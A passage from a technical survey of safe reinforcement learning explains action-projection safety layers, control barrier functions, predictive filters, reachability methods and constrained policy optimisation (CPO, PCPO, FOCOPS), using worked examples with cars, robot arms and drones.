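Errors may also grow as the policy improves and visits states that random actions rarely reached. Dalal and colleagues saw no benefit from continuing to train g during reinforcement learning. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which applies the same closed form to simulated driving, trains the linear model alongside the policy to deal with this shift.

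### Two constraints at once

Suppose one wall requires a₁ ≤ 0.5, another requires a₂ ≤ 0.5, and the policy proposes (1, 1). The closed form corrects for only one wall and returns (0.5, 1) or (1, 0.5), so the agent may still hit the other. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their tasks. For other systems, they suggest merging constraints, for example by using the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal.

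Merging is less practical when several agents must avoid one another, because every movement affects several distances. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) trained three simulated agents to reach their targets without colliding. They replaced the closed form with a numerical solver that handles all six constraints together, and this prevented every collision under normal conditions.

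They then made the task harder, either by starting the agents in unsafe positions or by disturbing them after each step. The solver now found no solution in 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of episodes with disturbances, because some states leave no safe action. When this happened, the layer could not correct the proposed action.

They let the solver exceed a limit, but with a large penalty. This soft version gives the same answer as the original when a safe action exists and the penalty is large enough. When no safe action exists, it keeps the excess small. The table shows the average number of collisions over 8,000 training episodes.

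| Safety layer | Unsafe starts | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174,267 | 194,844 |
| Hard constraints | 27,210 | 112,190 |
| Soft constraints | 3,977 | 3,899 |

The soft layer prevented about 98% of collisions in both tests. In the test with disturbances, the agents earned similar rewards with and without it. But in the test with unsafe starts, their average reward was −136 with the soft layer and −94 without any layer. The published algorithm also adds exploration noise after the projection, so nothing checks whether the noise makes the action unsafe.

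With only a few constraints, a safety layer can find the exact solution without a general solver. Dalal and colleagues mention trying every combination of active constraints, and *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated four-rotor drone. Its layer corrects three torques subject to four limits on tilt and a Lyapunov descent condition. At most three independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 26 combinations to check. The computer can check them in parallel, so the layer was fast enough to train the drone in 4,096 simulations at the same time.

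On the path used in training, the drone never exceeded its roll limit of 60 degrees, and its average sideways error was 0.069 metres, compared with 0.157 without the layer. When it started far from the path, it rolled by up to 99.9 degrees. The solver had found a solution at every step, so the cause was probably the one-step forecast or a torque that the motors couldn't deliver. With an approximate solver for the same five constraints, the maximum roll was 71.5 degrees.

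### Who protects the data collection?

Dalal and colleagues' count of zero violations starts after the forecast has been trained. The 1,000 random episodes before that had no safety layer, and some could end in a violation. Such violations are harmless in a simulator. For a real system, Dalal and colleagues rely on a cautious backup controller, which many industrial plants already have, to take over when a reading approaches its limit. The operator can set the takeover threshold below the true limit to leave a margin.

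The method therefore requires the plant to already have a controller that can rescue it from random actions. Existing logs would avoid the need for random actions, but they may be poor training data. A careful operator who holds the same setting for hours produces data much like the episodes that repeated one action, and training on those episodes made the layer worse.

### OptLayer: constraints written by hand

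If the designer knows the constraints, they don't need to be learned. A few months before the safety layer, *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) built a complete quadratic-program solver into a policy network. Like the safety layer, the solver finds the closest permitted action, but it accepts any number of linear constraints.

For a robot arm, many of these constraints come straight from the manufacturer's specifications. Limits on joint positions, velocities and torques are all linear in the next joint movement. To avoid collisions, OptLayer limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. Let s be the distance to the obstacle, s₁ the distance at which the constraint switches on and s₀ the minimum safe distance. The constraint is

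ds/dt ≥ −ξ (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

where ξ is the fastest approach allowed at distance s₁. Halfway between s₁ and s₀ the arm may approach at half that speed, and at s₀ it may not approach at all. If it is already closer than s₀, it must move away.

The solver uses an interior-point method, which repeatedly solves linear equations to improve an initial guess. It usually needed about five rounds, but Pham and colleagues always ran ten so that the network could process many states in parallel.

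They tested OptLayer on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, with 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In simulation, they compared four training methods, which differed in which action the robot executed and which action the network learned from. The table shows how long each method took to reach an average reward of 700.

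| Executed action | Action used for learning | Episodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected | Corrected | never reached | – |
| Corrected | Both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never collided when it executed corrected actions. Without corrections, it learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. The last method learns from each step twice, first from the proposed action with a penalty for violating the constraints, then from the corrected action with its full reward. Solving the quadratic program added only 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step, and the faster learning more than made up for the extra time.

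Pham and colleagues then tested policies trained in simulation on a real arm. The policy trained without OptLayer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon down, while the one trained with OptLayer went around it. They also trained the real arm from scratch on a simpler task, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle. The arm didn't touch the cake in six hours of training.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the arm's safety depended on knowing where everything was. In the tests with the trained policies, a camera tracked markers attached to the obstacle. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such a perception system can undermine the constraints, and that constraints are hard to write down when the dynamics are uncertain.

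### Faster projection layers

A general solver takes a lot of computation during training, because each network update may need thousands of projections. Training also has to pass gradients back through these projections, and the gradients can be zero or lose information. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) and *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) both discuss this problem.

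Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) address the speed problem in *Pinet*, presented at ICLR in 2026. Their layer, Πnet, projects a network's output y onto a set defined by equations Ey = q and inequalities l ≤ Cy ≤ u, where C is now a matrix. Projecting onto the whole set is hard, so they introduce a variable z = Cy and split the problem in two. The equations Ey = q and z = Cy define a flat surface, and the limits l ≤ z ≤ u define a box. Each has a simple closed-form projection. Πnet alternates between the two using Douglas–Rachford splitting, which converges to the projection onto the original set.

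Πnet computes its training gradient at the solution, where another round would change nothing. Differentiating this condition gives a system of linear equations for the gradient. Πnet therefore does not need to trace the gradient back through every round, and its memory use does not grow with the number of rounds.

The table gives median times for a convex benchmark. The small problems have 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and the large ones have ten times as many of each. JAXopt is an earlier differentiable solver that runs on graphics processors. OSQP is a standard solver, which here reuses calculations between similar problems.

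| Problems solved | Πnet | JAXopt | OSQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small | 5.5 ms | 14 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 1,024 small | 13 ms | 160 ms | 620 ms |
| 1 large | 6.3 ms | 63 ms | 60 ms |
| 1,024 large | 0.28 s | 21.5 s | 62 s |

OSQP is nine times faster than Πnet for a robot that needs one small projection at a time, so it would be the better choice there. Πnet works best with large batches, such as those from thousands of parallel simulations. Grontas and colleagues also used it to plan vehicle trajectories of up to 750 steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints.

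Πnet was not tested on reinforcement learning, and the vehicle plans did not include constraints to prevent collisions between vehicles. The permitted set must also be convex. Because Πnet stops after a fixed number of rounds, its output satisfies the equations but may slightly violate the inequalities. The benchmark accepted violations of up to 0.001. Most safety limits are inequalities, so a designer would have to tighten them a little.

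Other researchers have returned to closed forms. *CAffNet* (2026) breaks a set of linear constraints into smaller groups and combines closed-form projections for them. It allows any number of constraints and drops the safety layer's assumption that only one is active. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) applies closed-form projection to robot assembly tasks with contact-force limits of 5 and 10 newtons. None of the existing safety layers in its comparison was best on every task at both limits.

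A network can also learn to approximate the projection. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) tested this on two simulated navigation tasks with hazards, using 50 random seeds. The resulting policies were more cautious than those of the other algorithms, which included Lagrangian methods, and they earned less reward, sometimes much less.

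## Safe sets the agent can stay in: barrier functions and predictive filters

A car is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². A safety layer that looks only 0.1 seconds ahead accepts any action, because it predicts that the car will still be about 9 m from the wall. But the car needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from now on. The safety layer would not reject any action until the car was about 1 m away, when braking could hardly help.

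Even when the one-step forecast is correct, as it is here, an action that breaks no constraint now can leave no safe action later. A fixed margin is a poor remedy. Keeping 5 m from the wall is enough only at speeds up to 6.3 m/s, yet at 1 m/s the car needs just 12.5 cm.

Restricting the car to states from which it can still stop fixes this. At speed v it needs v²/8 metres to stop, so its distance d from the wall must satisfy d ≥ v²/8. At 10 m from the wall, the car may drive at up to 8.9 m/s. A car in this set can always stay in it by braking fully when it reaches the edge, so the set is invariant. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) defines the safe set as the largest invariant set that satisfies the constraints. A system can leave the set only by crossing its edge, so a filter has to intervene only there, and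 the agent may do anything in the interior.

For most systems, the safe set is harder to write down than a stopping distance. The designer can propose a formula for the set, check each state as it comes up by planning an escape from it, or compute the whole set in advance.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function h is nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use the discrete-time condition

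h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now), with 0 ≤ η ≤ 1

In every safe state, at least one available action must satisfy the condition. If the agent takes only such actions, h is at least (1 − η)ᵏ times its starting value after k steps, so it never becomes negative. With η = 0.1, each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. With η = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. That is enough if h accounts for stopping distance, as h = d − v²/8 does. With h = d, the condition is the same short-sighted check as before.

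In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh for some α > 0. If the car brakes at rate b, then h = d − v²/8 changes at the rate −v + vb/4, and the condition becomes

b ≥ 4 (1 − αh/v)

Suppose α = 1 per second and the car is moving at 10 m/s. At 22.5 m from the wall, h = 10 and the car doesn't need to brake. At 20 m, h = 7.5 and it must brake at 1 m/s² or more. At 12.5 m, h = 0 and it must brake fully. The filter therefore starts to intervene gently, well before full braking is necessary.

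This constraint is linear in b. The continuous-time condition has this form whenever the action enters the dynamics linearly, and a filter with one such condition can use the safety layer's closed-form projection.

### Learning behind a barrier

Cheng and colleagues combined a barrier with ordinary reinforcement learning and a model that improves during training. They write the dynamics as

next state = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

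where f and g come from a rough model and d is its unknown error. A Gaussian process estimates the error, with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s). The barrier is linear, h(s) = p·s + q, so several barriers together describe a region with flat sides. When the policy proposes an action u, the filter looks for the smallest correction a by solving a quadratic program:

minimise ‖a‖ + Kε

subject to p·[ f + g(u + a) + μ ] + q − k |p|·σ ≥ (1 − η) h(s) − ε

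and to the limits of the motors. The term k|p|·σ allows for errors in the model. As the agent collects data, σ shrinks and the filter permits more. The slack variable ε ≥ 0 softens the constraint, as in the safety layer of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, and an enormous penalty K, for example 10¹², keeps the filter from using slack unless it has to.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ if the program never requires slack in that set. They set k according to δ. Using k = 2 gives 95% confidence, but only for each prediction separately, as in the pendulum test of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

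They tested the filter with two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), in two simulations. In the first, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright, and the rough model overestimated both its mass and its length by 40%. The pendulum never left this region during training with the filter, whereas both algorithms violated the limit severely without it. Under the first filtered policy, the pendulum stayed near the edge of the region, and the filter repeatedly intervened to keep it inside. By the end of training, the policy held it upright and the filter no longer intervened.

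A limit on the angle alone has the same defect as a limit on the distance to the wall, because a fast pendulum cannot stop at once. The motor was probably strong enough to make up for this, since at the edge of the region it could accelerate the pendulum more than three times as hard as gravity did.

In the other simulation, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from its neighbours. Its model ignored the car's own friction and predicted the other drivers badly. No violations occurred with the filter, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, but it still drove safely with the filter.

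Cheng and colleagues also start each policy update from the corrected action instead of the one the policy proposed. If the filter steers a car round an obstacle, the next update starts from the action that avoided it. To do this, their algorithm adds the earlier corrections to the policy before each new round, using a neural network to approximate their sum. The approximation cannot affect safety, because the quadratic program still checks the final action, but it invalidates the paper's performance guarantee.

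### What slack does to the guarantee

When the filter does use slack, the guarantee applies to a larger set. Suppose every step satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now) − ε

Adding ε/η to both sides gives

h(next) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η) [ h(now) + ε/η ]

This is the original barrier condition for the function h + ε/η, so the system stays where h ≥ −ε/η. If h is a distance, with η = 0.1 and ε = 5 cm, the system may end up to 50 cm beyond the limit. A small η makes the filter intervene earlier, but it also lets small violations accumulate. The result holds only if the required slack never exceeds ε anywhere in the larger set.

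Cheng and colleagues call this graceful degradation, but whether it is graceful depends on what lies beyond the limit. The car at 10 m and 10 m/s has h = −2.5, and full braking keeps h at that value. With η = 0.1, the filter needs a slack of 0.25 at every step, and the bound is h ≥ −2.5. This means the car stops at most 2.5 m past the limit, but the limit is a wall, so the car hits it. A designer who knows how much slack to expect can move the limit back by ε/η.

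Finding a valid h is the larger difficulty. Cheng and colleagues assume the designer supplies one and acknowledge that computing it is hard.

### Predictive filters: a backup plan for every action

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, require only a small terminal set in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe. For the car, this could be the set of states in which it stands still in front of the wall. Before each action, the filter looks for a plan of N actions u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that solves

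minimise ‖u₀ − u‖

where u is the agent's proposal. The plan must satisfy all constraints at every step and end in the terminal set. If a plan can begin with u, the filter executes u. Otherwise, it executes the closest first action for which a plan exists.

Suppose the model is exact and the filter has just executed u₀. The system is then where the plan predicted, so the remaining actions u₁, …, u_N₋₁ are still a valid plan, one step shorter. If the filter can't find a new N-step plan, it can follow the old one until it finds a new one or the system reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. A single valid plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the system safe forever, whatever the agent proposes.

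The length of the plan limits what the agent may do. In 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s, so the filter has no valid plan at higher speeds, even if the wall is a kilometre away. Longer plans let the agent do more but take longer to compute, and the filter has to compute one at every step.

A real system will not end up exactly where the model predicts. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore plan with limits that become stricter further into the future, which leaves room to correct deviations later. The plan must also avoid states and actions where the model is too uncertain. They prove that, for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the system safe at the required probability if the model error is small enough. The proof assumes that feedback can pull the system back towards a nearby planned path.

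Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of the bottom, so the filter accepted an action only if the pendulum could still get back down safely. The filter tightened the limits over its 20-step plan, reaching a 38% reduction by the end. They chose this amount by simulation instead of deriving it from the theorem. After eight episodes, totaling 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached the top without a violation. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

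If a disturbance is larger than the tightening allows for, there may be no valid plan of any length. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add slack to the planning problem so that it always has a solution. They combine this with tighter constraints and a barrier function for the terminal set, and show that the system converges back to states from which a valid plan exists. The system may violate constraints on the way back.

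### Reachability: computing the whole set

Fisac and colleagues compute the largest safe set before learning starts. Let l(x) be a function that is positive where the constraints hold and negative where they don't, such as the signed distance to a wall. The value function V(x) is the lowest value l reaches starting from state x when the controller maximizes that lowest value and a disturbance minimizes it. The safe set is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0.

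For the car without disturbances, V = d − v²/8, the same function used as a barrier above. If a disturbance can reduce the braking deceleration by 1.5 m/s², only 2.5 m/s² is guaranteed. Then V = d − v²/5, and the stopping distance at 10 m/s grows from 12.5 to 20 m.

When there is no formula, a computer can find V on a grid of states. It starts with V = l and repeatedly applies a rule that, in discrete time, reads

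V(x) = min( l(x), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(next) )

until the values stop changing. Fisac and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Their filter lets the agent act freely where V > 0. Elsewhere, it takes the action that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. They prefer this to the closest safe action because it gives the system more room if the model is wrong.

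The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the grid that Berkenkamp and colleagues use. A full model of a quadrotor has twelve state variables, so even ten grid points per variable would make a trillion points. Fisac and colleagues used two variables, height and vertical speed, and left the rest to a conventional controller. They point to newer methods that split a large system into loosely connected parts.

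Their experiment used a real quadrotor that had to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. All the policy's weights started at zero, so the quadrotor fell at first. Near the floor, the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the ground. For a while, the quadrotor fell and recovered repeatedly. After about 40 seconds the learned policy could climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target height. The quadrotor never crashed, but the interventions slowed learning because the agent learned little about its own commands while the filter was in control.

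This guarantee assumes a bound on the disturbance. Fisac and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the bound is correct at every state on one level set {V = α}, where α lies between zero and the current value of V, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. This is enough because the system would have to cross that level set to reach an unsafe state. The quadrotor can check its measurements against the bound as it flies, and the filter can take over when they are no longer consistent with it.

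In a test of this check, a fan blew at the quadrotor from the ground, a disturbance the model did not include. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the airflow. The tested version checks the model only at the current state, which is fast enough for flight but gives only a local guarantee.

The safe set can be computed exactly for systems with finitely many states and actions. One can start with all permitted states and keep deleting those in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses such a calculation to block every action that could take the agent out of the safe set.

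For large continuous systems, neural networks can approximate V, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the approximation is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on simulated navigation tasks. One filter simulated the outcome of each proposed action before accepting it, and the agent had no violations during training. The other used a learned value function, which greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside the policy, using records that include unsafe transitions. The agent has to produce those transitions first, so the filter cannot protect it at the beginning of training.

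### When safety and progress conflict

A barrier keeps a system in a set, while a Lyapunov function drives it to a target. To compare the two, take a Lyapunov function V (not the reachability value function) and let h = c − V, so that the safe set is {V ≤ c}. The barrier condition becomes

V(next) ≤ V(now) + η (c − V(now))

If V = 2, c = 10 and η = 0.1, V may rise to 2.8 in one step. The condition forbids V from rising only when η = 0, the case Cheng and colleagues identify as the Lyapunov condition. Even then V can stay constant forever, so progress towards the target requires a strict decrease, as in Perkins and Barto's first theorem.

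The greater freedom of a barrier can be useful. It would have let Perkins and Barto's pendulum lose energy briefly to turn round sooner, but also hang still forever.

An agent that needs both guarantees can impose both conditions, but they may contradict each other. Suppose a robot is 1 m in front of a wall and its target is 3 m behind it. Let V = ½ × 4² = 8, half the squared distance to the target, and let u be the robot's speed towards the wall. The descent condition dV/dt ≤ −V becomes −4u ≤ −8, so u must be at least 2. The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −h, where h = 1 is the distance to the wall, requires u to be at most 1, so no speed satisfies both. Requiring a slower descent only delays the conflict until the robot is closer to the wall.

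The usual solution is to enforce the barrier strictly and add slack to the descent condition:

minimise (u − u_π)² + Kδ² subject to −4u ≤ −8 + δ and u ≤ 1

where u_π is the policy's proposal. For large K, the robot approaches at speed 1 and δ = 4. It slows down as it gets closer and stops at the wall. It is safe, but it never reaches its target. With slack on the barrier instead, the robot would keep its promise of progress by driving into the wall.

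If there is a way around the wall, a better Lyapunov function can remove the conflict, as the harmonic functions of Singh and colleagues did. The two conditions also need not conflict in practice. For the simulated drone of Cesareo and colleagues, the solver always found torques that met both.

### Filters on real machines

Much recent work on hardware does not run the filter and the learning together on the machine. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation with a barrier filter, then ran it on the real robot without one. The robot walked round obstacles even when its commands directed it into them. It also climbed 0.3 m steps, where a policy trained without the barrier stumbled.

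However, a policy can come to depend on a filter. Yang and colleagues tested policies in 1,000 environments of a simulated navigation task. A policy trained with only the filter succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter on, but in 38.7% with it off. A policy that had never had a filter succeeded in 51.4%. When a penalty for proposing unsafe actions was added during training, the policy succeeded in 99.0% with the filter on and 92.7% with it off. The humanoid's training included this penalty.

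*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) instead adds a barrier filter to policies that have already finished training. On a Kinova Gen3 arm and a Unitree H1 humanoid, the filter substantially reduced constraint violations but also somewhat reduced task performance. These results apply to deployment and do not show that the robots could have learned safely.

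A weaker check allows learning on the machine itself. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a racing car learns on board while a filter stops any attempt in which the car points too far from the planned direction. The permitted angle grows after each successful lap and shrinks after the car crosses the edge of the track, so the filter cannot guarantee that the car will stay on the track.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, trained a policy on a physical cart with a pole. Instead of switching suddenly to a safe controller, their method executes

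(1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

where λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the danger grows. Random exploration shrinks at the same time. At λ = 0.5, its variance is a quarter of the original. Singh and colleagues mixed two safe policies in the same way. Here only one of the two actions is safe, so λ has to be large enough. Cao and colleagues derive it from a limit on the probability of an unsafe action, assuming that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions.

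In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a real race car learn online with a cautious baseline policy in reserve, and the car satisfied its constraint throughout learning. The baseline came from 25,000 recorded transitions, or about ten minutes of driving. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the constraint cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the car took the proposed action and the baseline drove from then on. If the sum is below the limit, the car takes the action, and otherwise the baseline drives.

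If the limit is 5 and the car has already incurred a cost of 3, the algorithm accepts an action with an estimated further cost of 1.5 and rejects one with 2.5, ignoring discounting. As with a predictive filter, each accepted action leaves a way to return control to the baseline within the limit, because the estimate already includes the cost of doing so. The proof assumes that the baseline is safe under every model consistent with the initial data, and that the model's error bounds hold throughout learning. The guarantee limits the expected total cost in each episode, so unlike an invariant set, it does not rule out a crash in a particular run.

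## Projecting the policy update: from CPO to Lyapunov projections

A filter corrects a policy's actions but leaves the policy itself unsafe. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection (2025)* objects that the filtered policy's parameters are not certified, and that the designer has to know the constraints explicitly. The alternative is to constrain how the learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters after each batch of experience, which can keep the new policy's expected total cost within the limit. The policy can then run without a filter, but the guarantee covers only an average over runs, as in any CMDP.

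### Judging a policy before running it

The algorithm has to judge the new policy with data from the old one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the best-known way of doing this, usually called CPO. It starts from an exact formula. Write D(π) for the expected total constraint cost of a policy π. Let A_D(x, a), the constraint advantage, be the extra constraint cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state x and then follows π, compared with following π straight away. For a new policy π′,

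D(π′) − D(π) = E[ A_D(x, a) ] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the actions π′ chooses in the states it visits. The algorithm can compute what π′ would do in any given state, but not which states π′ would reach. CPO therefore averages over the states that π visited.

Suppose a robot spends 90% of its time in a corridor and 10% near a staircase. A new policy has an average constraint advantage of −0.01 in the corridor and +0.09 near the stairs. These average to zero over the old policy's states, so CPO predicts no change in cost. But if the new policy spends half its time near the stairs, the true average is 0.04, and with γ = 0.99 the expected discounted cost rises by 4.

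The prediction is good when the two policies are similar, because they then visit similar states. CPO keeps them similar with a trust region, borrowed from TRPO. This limits the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to an average of at most δ over the visited states. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01. If a policy draws a single number from a normal distribution of fixed width, this limit lets the mean move by about 14% of the standard deviation.

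### The update and the recovery step

A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO approximates. Let Δ be the change in the parameters. CPO solves

maximise g·Δ subject to v + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the expected reward and b the gradient of the expected constraint cost. The number v = D(π) − d₀ is the current policy's excess over the limit, which is negative if the policy respects it. The matrix H describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. With a single constraint the solution has a closed form,

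Δ = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ

where λ and ν are multipliers for the two constraints. The multiplier ν does the same job as the one in the Lagrangian method, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update instead of adjusting it gradually. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both constraints.

If a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, the trust region is a disc of radius 1. With g = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 0, the best step for reward alone is (1, 0), which would raise the constraint cost by 0.6. CPO takes (0.8, −0.6) instead, gaining 0.8 in reward with no predicted change in constraint cost.

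If the policy is too far over the limit, no step in the trust region can bring it back, and the problem has no solution. With v = 1.5 in the same example, the largest reduction available is 1. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the constraint cost most:

Δ = −√( 2δ / (b·H⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b

This gives (−0.6, −0.8). The excess falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the expected reward falls by 0.6.

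### What the worst-case bound allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO could solve its update exactly, without linearising anything, the new policy would satisfy

D(π′) ≤ d₀ + √(2δ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

where A_max is the largest average constraint advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring sign. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) turns a cost per step into a total. The other appears because a small change in behaviour at each step can add up, over many steps, to a large change in where the agent goes.

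With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A_max = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If the constraint cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues' experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the excess to about 560, with limits from 0.1 to 10. Reducing the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 would take a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 20,000 times smaller than theirs. This somewhat overstates the reduction needed, since A_max also shrinks as the policies get closer. The excess doesn't accumulate, because every update uses the same limit.

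The paper also contains an update that would respect the limit exactly by adding the worst-case prediction error to the predicted cost before comparing it with d₀. Achiam and colleagues gave up this strict guarantee and used a fixed trust region instead, because the exact update's steps would have been too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the bound, notes that neither version accounts for errors in estimating advantages from samples.

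### CPO in its own tests

In practice, CPO came much closer to the limit than the bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a constraint cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a simple humanoid.

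CPO kept the constraint cost near the limit in every task, and with the point mass it followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but did not stay there throughout training. In the ant's Circle task, its cost jumped around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Fixed penalties did worse. In the same task, a penalty weight of 1 led to enormous constraint costs, and with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

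Most of these results are for a stricter cost than the real one. To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. This made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error. Without it, CPO slightly violated the true constraint.

### Step first, project afterwards

CPO's recovery step makes no attempt to preserve reward. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), avoid a separate recovery mode by splitting every update in two. PCPO first takes the best step for reward in the trust region, ignoring the constraint:

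Δ₁ = √( 2δ / (g·H⁻¹g) ) H⁻¹g

It then moves to the nearest parameters whose predicted constraint cost is within the limit:

Δ = Δ₁ − max(0, (b·Δ₁ + v) / (b·L⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b

This is the projection onto a single linear constraint from the first section, applied to parameters instead of an action. The projection measures distance by KL divergence when L = H, and by Euclidean distance between parameter vectors when L is the identity matrix.

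In the two-parameter example with v = 0, PCPO reaches (0.64, −0.48) and gains 0.64 in reward, less than CPO's 0.8. More generally, CPO's predicted gain is at least as large as that of the KL version of PCPO when the current policy is within the limit, because PCPO's result then lies in the set that CPO searches.

PCPO's advantage appears when the policy is over the limit. With v = 1.5, PCPO moves to (−0.26, −1.68), which removes the whole predicted excess and lowers the reward by only 0.26, compared with 0.6 for CPO's recovery step. But the step has length 1.7, well outside the trust region of radius 1, where the linear prediction is less reliable. Yang and colleagues' worst-case bound reflects this because, for a policy over the limit, it has the same form as CPO's but with δ replaced by δ + v²/(2 b·H⁻¹b).

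"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" compares PCPO with earlier methods on Circle, Gather and two traffic simulations, one with traffic lights and one with a fleet of autonomous vehicles at a bottleneck. Each result comes from five runs. Overall, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. With the point mass, it violated the constraint 66 times less than CPO on Circle and 15 times less on Gather for the same reward.

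The settings probably favoured PCPO. All algorithms used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the CPO paper, which makes CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter but doesn't limit PCPO's projection. CPO also ran without its learned safety margin. In the traffic tasks the limit was 0, so any constraint cost put a policy over it, and CPO must have spent much of its training in recovery. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) concludes from the same results that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO.

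Projecting with Euclidean distance satisfied the constraints better, while projecting with KL divergence improved the reward more steadily. Yang and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of H, which the Euclidean correction doesn't use, can send the KL correction in a bad direction, especially in large networks.

### Avoiding the large matrix

Both methods need products with H⁻¹, and H has a row and a column for every parameter of the network. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids it. It first finds the best permitted policy without requiring that a network can represent it:

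π*(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) exp( [A(x, a) − ν A_D(x, a)] / λ )

where A is the reward advantage. It then trains the network to imitate π* by ordinary gradient descent. CPO's worst-case bound applies to π* if λ and ν are exact, but computing them is impractical. FOCOPS therefore keeps λ fixed and raises ν whenever the current policy exceeds the limit, as the Lagrangian method does, so it can also react too late. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), or CUP, keeps PCPO's sequence of a reward step and a projection but also carries it out with first-order methods.

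### Lyapunov constraints for continuous actions

All these methods constrain an average over states. The 2018 Lyapunov method constrains each state separately, but it chooses from a finite list of actions, so it cannot set a continuous value such as a steering angle. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues (preprint 2019, Conference on Robot Learning 2020), extends the method to continuous actions.

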